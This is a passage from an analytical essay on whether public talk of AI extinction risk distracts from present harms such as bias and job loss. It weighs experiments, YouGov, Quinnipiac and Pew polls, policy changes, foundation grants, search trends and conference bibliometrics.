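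Readers tend to repeat the claim in Hoes and Gilardi's title. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models*, for example, reports that the headlines raised concern about catastrophe without reducing concern about current harms, and leaves out the fall in Study 2.

Researchers can test for the absence of an effect. Hou, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?*, had 97 people read articles about catastrophic risks and other major harms from AI, and compared their answers before and after. They calculated Bayes factors, which measure how many times more probable the data are under one hypothesis than under another. Participants' view of AI's effect on society clearly worsened. Their answers on whether AI will replace human workers were about seven times more probable if the reading had no effect than if it had one, which is moderate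 evidence of no effect.

In their questions about work, Hou and colleagues asked people what AI will be able to do and whether they would prefer it to a human doctor or teacher, not how much they worry about losing jobs. So Hou and colleagues weren't testing distraction. But applying the same calculation to the Zurich data would show how far each result supports the title.

### The reverse effect and the authors' conclusion

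Some people who worry about extinction make the opposite complaint, that attention to smaller present-day problems has derailed work on the risk that could kill everyone. The article's chart includes the people who read about immediate harms, but its text gives no estimate of how those headlines changed their ratings of existential risks. That effect may differ from the effect of extinction headlines on ratings of immediate harms. For instance, existential risks start with lower ratings for capability and likelihood, so those ratings have less room to fall and more room to rise.

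Hoes and Gilardi argue that fears about alarmist coverage "may be exaggerated". Gilardi said in the press release that public discourse "shouldn't be 'either-or'" and that people need to understand both immediate and potential future challenges. Hoes put the finding more cautiously, saying that discussing long-term risks does not "automatically" make people less alert to present problems.

Her wording fits the evidence better than the title because it allows for a result like Study 2's. Gilardi's advice is also reasonable for individual readers. People who had just read five stories about extinction still thought bias, misinformation and job loss more likely than a catastrophe, and in Study 3 they rated them about as serious. This is decent evidence that a person can take both kinds of risk seriously.

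## Evidence from other message tests, polls, policy and funding

Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025), in *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, showed people competing messages about AI side by side, and the message about extinction came last. If catastrophe "sells too well", as the ethicists in BMJ wrote, that message should have beaten one about jobs.

### Which messages move people

On 20 and 21 October 2025 they showed 1,063 Americans 18 short messages, three on each of six themes: jobs, children, weapons of mass destruction, mental health, inequality and existential risk. Each person answered 15 questions, picking the most and the least compelling of four random messages each time. The team wanted to know what would get people to sign a petition or contact their representative. Messages about jobs did best, followed by those about children.

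The average respondent saw a message about existential risk ten times (15 × 4 × 3/18 = 10), yet messages about jobs still won. This is some evidence that messages about catastrophe don't overshadow others shown alongside them. But it isn't a test of distraction, because everyone saw the same mixture. To find out whether extinction messages weaken the appeal of messages about jobs, the team would have needed a second group that saw no extinction messages.

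The ranking is a little less reliable than the paper's summary suggests. The summary calls existential risk the weakest theme "across all demographics", yet it came fourth of six among 18-to-24-year-olds. Each theme also had only three messages, so a single unpopular one, about a chatbot therapist, lowered the whole mental health score. In focus groups, people cared a lot about jobs but seldom thought of them as a political matter, because they felt it was up to them to retrain.

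Trippenbach and colleagues are campaigners as well as researchers. Two of the four work at the Seismic Foundation, and they count themselves among the people whom early warnings of "mortal danger" moved to action. They might be expected to want extinction messages to succeed, which makes their result somewhat more credible, although before presenting their test they argue at length that such messages fail. They advise talking about jobs and children, so that the public demands rules that also reduce catastrophic risks. If other campaigners take this advice, people who fear extinction will spend their money publicising immediate harms.

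Another experiment, with 1,200 Americans, seems at first to contradict this one. It compared fearful, hopeful and mixed appeals about existential risk with a control group. The fearful appeal raised people's estimate of the risk the most and had the clearest effect on support for a six-month pause in AI development. All three appeals increased support for regulating AI, and the hopeful one increased it most, partly by convincing people that regulation would work.

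The two results are compatible, because a message can be the weakest of six and still be better than no message. The second experiment is also relevant to Häggström's point that alarm about extinction might increase the total attention AI gets. Critics who want rules on biased software should welcome more support for regulation if it extends to those rules. Support for "regulation" in general may not, because someone frightened of extinction may be thinking only of future systems.

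### Trends in two kinds of worry

Polls can't isolate the effect of extinction talk, but they reflect years of real news rather than five headlines, and some measure concern directly, unlike Hoes and Gilardi's ratings. YouGov (2026) surveyed 1,099 American adults from 31 March to 2 April and found that 63 percent were very concerned about deepfakes, 45 percent about AI replacing jobs, 37 percent about AI reinforcing bias and only 18 percent about AI ending the human race. These results are better evidence than Hoes and Gilardi's own ratings for their statement that people are much more concerned about immediate harms.

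Our World in Data warns that long-run, comparable opinion data on AI is rare. But YouGov has repeated some of its questions, and YouGov (2025) compared the answers from March and June 2025. The table adds the figures from spring 2026.

| Concern among US adults | March 2025 | June 2025 | March–April 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI ending the human race (very or somewhat concerned) | 37% | 43% | 45% |
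| Deepfakes (very concerned) | 58% | 63% | 63% |
| Dependency on technology (very concerned) | 45% | 50% | 49% |
| Loss of human creativity and drive (very concerned) | 44% | 49% | 50% |
| Less face-to-face contact (very concerned) | 41% | 46% | 47% |

The figures for present harms rose along with the figure in the first row, but they should have fallen if people had a fixed amount of worry about AI. This doesn't prove that extinction talk took nothing away from concern about present harms. AI became more capable and more visible over the same year, which could have increased every kind of worry at once. The table would look the same if, for example, concern about deepfakes would have risen by eight points without any talk of extinction and the talk held the rise to five.

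The rises are also small. The June 2025 poll had a margin of error of about 4 points, so if the March poll was about as precise, a change between the two needs to be about √(4² + 4²) ≈ 5.7 points before chance becomes an unlikely explanation. Only the rise for extinction is that large, though the others are more believable because they lasted into the next spring. A bigger problem is that YouGov's article highlighted harms for which concern had grown, so the table may leave out others for which it hadn't. The share of workers concerned about losing their own job or some of their pay, for instance, was 35 percent in July 2023, 35 percent in June 2025 and 36 percent in spring 2026.

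Over a longer period, even the rise in concern about extinction disappears. On 3 April 2023, less than two weeks after the pause letter, YouGov (2023) asked 20,810 Americans the same question, and 46 percent were concerned. After three years of warnings, the figure was 45 percent. Pew Research Center's *Young adults in the U.S. are increasingly wary of AI* (2026) reports a similar pattern for AI in general. The share of Americans who feel more concerned than excited about it rose from 38 percent in 2022 to 52 percent in 2023, and was again 52 percent in June 2026. The distraction argument requires that people have become more preoccupied with extinction, and up to the spring of 2026 there is little sign of that in the American public as a whole.

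According to YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity*, the share of liberals concerned about extinction rose from 42 percent in 2023 to 61 percent in September 2026, while the share of conservatives went from 45 to 44 percent. Liberals are therefore the natural group in which to look for distraction. If worry about extinction crowds out other worries, their concern about bias and job loss should have fallen since 2023, or at least grown more slowly than that of conservatives. YouGov's results by party may point the other way. In its *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026), 53 percent of Democrats called the risks of AI very serious, against 29 percent of Republicans. But that question covers all risks together, and party is only a rough stand-in for ideology.

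### After the warnings of September 2026

In September 2026, AI companies called for a slower pace. Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), published on 30 September, found 73 percent of Americans very or somewhat concerned that future AI could threaten human survival. YouGov's figure in the spring was 45 percent, but differences in wording, rather than the companies' warnings, probably explain much of the gap. YouGov asked whether AI "will cause" the end of the human race, while Quinnipiac asked whether it "could potentially threaten" survival. When YouGov asked 1,287 British adults in an earlier December poll whether AI could eventually pose a threat to humanity, 75 percent were concerned.

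The Quinnipiac poll also found that 53 percent of respondents expected AI to do more harm than good in their day-to-day lives, little changed from March. That share would probably have dropped if the September warnings had distracted people from everyday harms. Asked to choose between two dangers, 52 percent worried more about humans using AI to harm humanity, and 33 percent about autonomous AI agents doing so.

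The second answer doesn't necessarily favour present harms over extinction, because humans using AI to do harm includes someone using it to make a deadly pathogen, which is one of the standard routes to extinction. But the answer suggests that stories of rogue machines had not taken over the public's idea of what could go wrong. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026), from 18 September, found that most Americans worried about AI models harming people on their own, and that they were also concerned about jobs. In the Quinnipiac poll, 74 percent of respondents had little or no trust in the leaders of AI companies, so executives who hoped to direct the public's attention would have had a sceptical audience.

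British polls showed a similar pattern. In May, before the September warnings, King's College London's *Public have more fear than hope on AI and future of work* (2026) reported that seven in ten people were worried about AI's economic effects and six in ten expected it to eliminate more jobs than it created. YouGov's *Britons are increasingly worried about the impact of AI* came out in the week of the warnings. By October, YouGov's *Britons are concerned about AI* reported that privacy and trust were the main worries, so a few weeks of headlines about catastrophe had not displaced such concerns.

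The concern people express in polls can be a poor guide to what they want politicians to do. Jain (2026), in *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care*, describes a poll of 3,008 registered voters from early summer. Twenty-seven percent thought it likely that AI would drive humanity extinct, but only 6 percent named AI as one of their top two issues. A quarter of all voters expected extinction but didn't name AI, which leaves about 2 percent who did both. Roughly one in fourteen of those who expected extinction therefore named AI as a top-two issue, about the same rate as among voters in general.

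So few voters rank AI of any kind among their top issues that extinction can't have taken much political priority from bias or job loss. Trippenbach and colleagues point out that when the public gives an issue low priority, elites and institutions mostly decide the policy. If that is right, the people in the polls and experiments had little influence over AI rules in these years, and the critics' case depends mainly on what happened inside governments, foundations and research groups.

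### Governments

Arvind Narayanan no longer believes that extinction talk harms the coalitions that campaign on present problems. When the Zurich paper appeared in 2025, he wrote that he had given up the distraction argument more than a year earlier, so the experiments were not what changed his mind. He argued that since President Biden's executive order on AI in October 2023, the safety and ethics camps have kept "benefiting from each other despite their general unwillingness to work together".

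The White House's executive order on AI is a good test case because it came five months after the *Statement on AI Risk*, at the height of the argument. It dealt with bias, fraud, privacy and job displacement as well as more extreme dangers. Joy Buolamwini, who had warned that same month that talk of hypothetical harms "shifts the flow of valuable resources and legislative attention", called the order "quite comprehensive". Members of Congress also introduced bipartisan bills that year on deepfakes, workers' rights, privacy and interference in elections. But introducing a bill is easy, and President Trump revoked the order in January 2025. Nobody knows how much more the order would have done about bias if extinction had never come up. Still, its contents don't fit the prediction that talk of extinction would push present harms off the agenda in 2023.

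Critics can find more support in Britain. At the government's AI Safety Summit in November 2023, three of the four roundtables on risk dealt with subjects related to extinction, and one with democracy, civil rights and fairness. The organisers had explained beforehand that existing international processes and national governments were better placed to deal with bias and misinformation. That is a sensible reason for one summit's programme, but it is less reassuring if the institutions that grow out of the summit inherit its priorities.

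In February 2025 the UK government renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute and announced that it would not focus on bias or freedom of speech. A public body with rare technical expertise was leaving bias, one of the best-documented immediate harms, to others, which is the kind of outcome critics had predicted. But the institute's new priorities were the use of AI for weapons, cyberattacks, fraud and child sexual abuse, and the last two are also immediate harms. The government justified the change by national security and economic growth. Attributing the change to extinction talk would require evidence, from internal papers or the officials involved, that the talk had influenced the decision.

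A rival explanation is political. Some people who worry about extinction complain that work on bias has damaged their cause, because the Trump administration and many in Congress came to associate the word "safety" with work on bias and stopped listening. This is an impression from people with a stake in the matter. If it is accurate, a government might drop bias from an institute's work because the subject had become politically awkward, without considering extinction at all. The two camps could also hurt each other by association, as well as help each other in the way Narayanan describes.

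*Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* contrasts the Zurich result with a broader argument by Domínguez Hernández and colleagues, who think the dominant priorities in AI governance can leave a "visibility gap" in which harms already on record, such as those to the economy or the environment, get overlooked. This could happen without changing anyone's mind about bias. If a government institute tests whether models can help make weapons but not whether they discriminate, legislators and journalists will have less evidence about discrimination than about weapons, however much they and the public care about it. To show that the gap exists, researchers would have to count what such bodies investigate. They would also need a comparison with countries where extinction talk had less influence to show that it caused the gap.

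### Grants and searches

In late 2023 an AI governance researcher who works closer to the extinction side reviewed grants from two large American foundations to groups concerned with present harms. The Ford Foundation gave Buolamwini's Algorithmic Justice League $570,000 over five years in 2021 and $1.33 million over three years in August 2023, a rise from about $114,000 to $443,000 a year. Ford's support for the Distributed AI Research Institute, which Timnit Gebru founded, rose from about $333,000 to $550,000 a year. In November 2023 ten philanthropies announced plans to spend more than $200 million on similar work.

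These grants rule out a sudden collapse in funding but not a slow decline. Foundations often take months to decide, so they may have been preparing the August grants before the spring warnings. The recipients are also too few and too well known to represent the whole field.

The same researcher used Google searches since January 2022 to estimate whether interest in existential risk raised or lowered interest in 14 other topics, after allowing for interest in AI generally. For ten of them, the estimate was indistinguishable from zero. As interest in existential risk rose, so did interest in Emily Bender and the Algorithmic Justice League, while interest in copyright and, very slightly, in "AI ethics" fell. The researcher concluded that copyright was the only present harm that may have lost attention, but the interval for "AI ethics", from −0.24 to −0.02 standard deviations, is also entirely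 below zero.

None of this should carry much weight, because the method assumes that only general interest in AI drives searches for both subjects, and the researcher admits that this is false. For example, newspaper reports of warnings about extinction often quote Bender as a critic, and readers who look her up may learn about her objections to the warnings but little about biased software.

Trippenbach and colleagues looked at a longer period and found that searches for "AI extinction" stayed extremely low, despite the pause letter, the extinction statement and the British summit. Searches for "AI regulation" were near zero until late August 2025, when they rose after the press reported on a present harm, suicides linked to chatbots, including a teenager's. These findings are awkward for both sides of the argument, because extinction was taking up little of the public's curiosity, but two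 years of warnings about it hadn't brought much new interest in AI rules either.

### Researchers

Critics also worry that talented people will choose to work on extinction instead of bias. For *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, Roytburg and Miller (2025) collected 6,442 papers on AI safety or ethics from twelve AI conferences between 2020 and 2025. They used keywords to classify 2,874 as purely on safety, 2,959 as purely on ethics and 609 as on both. About 83 percent of collaborations stayed within one field, and 5 percent of the papers accounted for more than 85 percent of the links between the two fields.

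Roytburg and Miller describe the distraction argument as one source of this divide and decline to judge whether it is correct. Their totals give no sign that safety has overwhelmed ethics at these conferences, especially since much of the work they count as safety is about the reliability of present systems and has little to do with extinction. But the balance could have changed during the six years the totals cover, and the two camps could still compete for the same grants and students even if they never write papers together.

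The 83 percent figure may also overstate the divide. Among authors with at least two papers in the collection, 51 percent had work that matched keywords from both lists. Some may have moved from ethics to safety after 2023, as the critics would predict, while others may have moved the other way or worked on both throughout. The conference records include publication dates, so researchers could check this by tracking the same authors from year to year.
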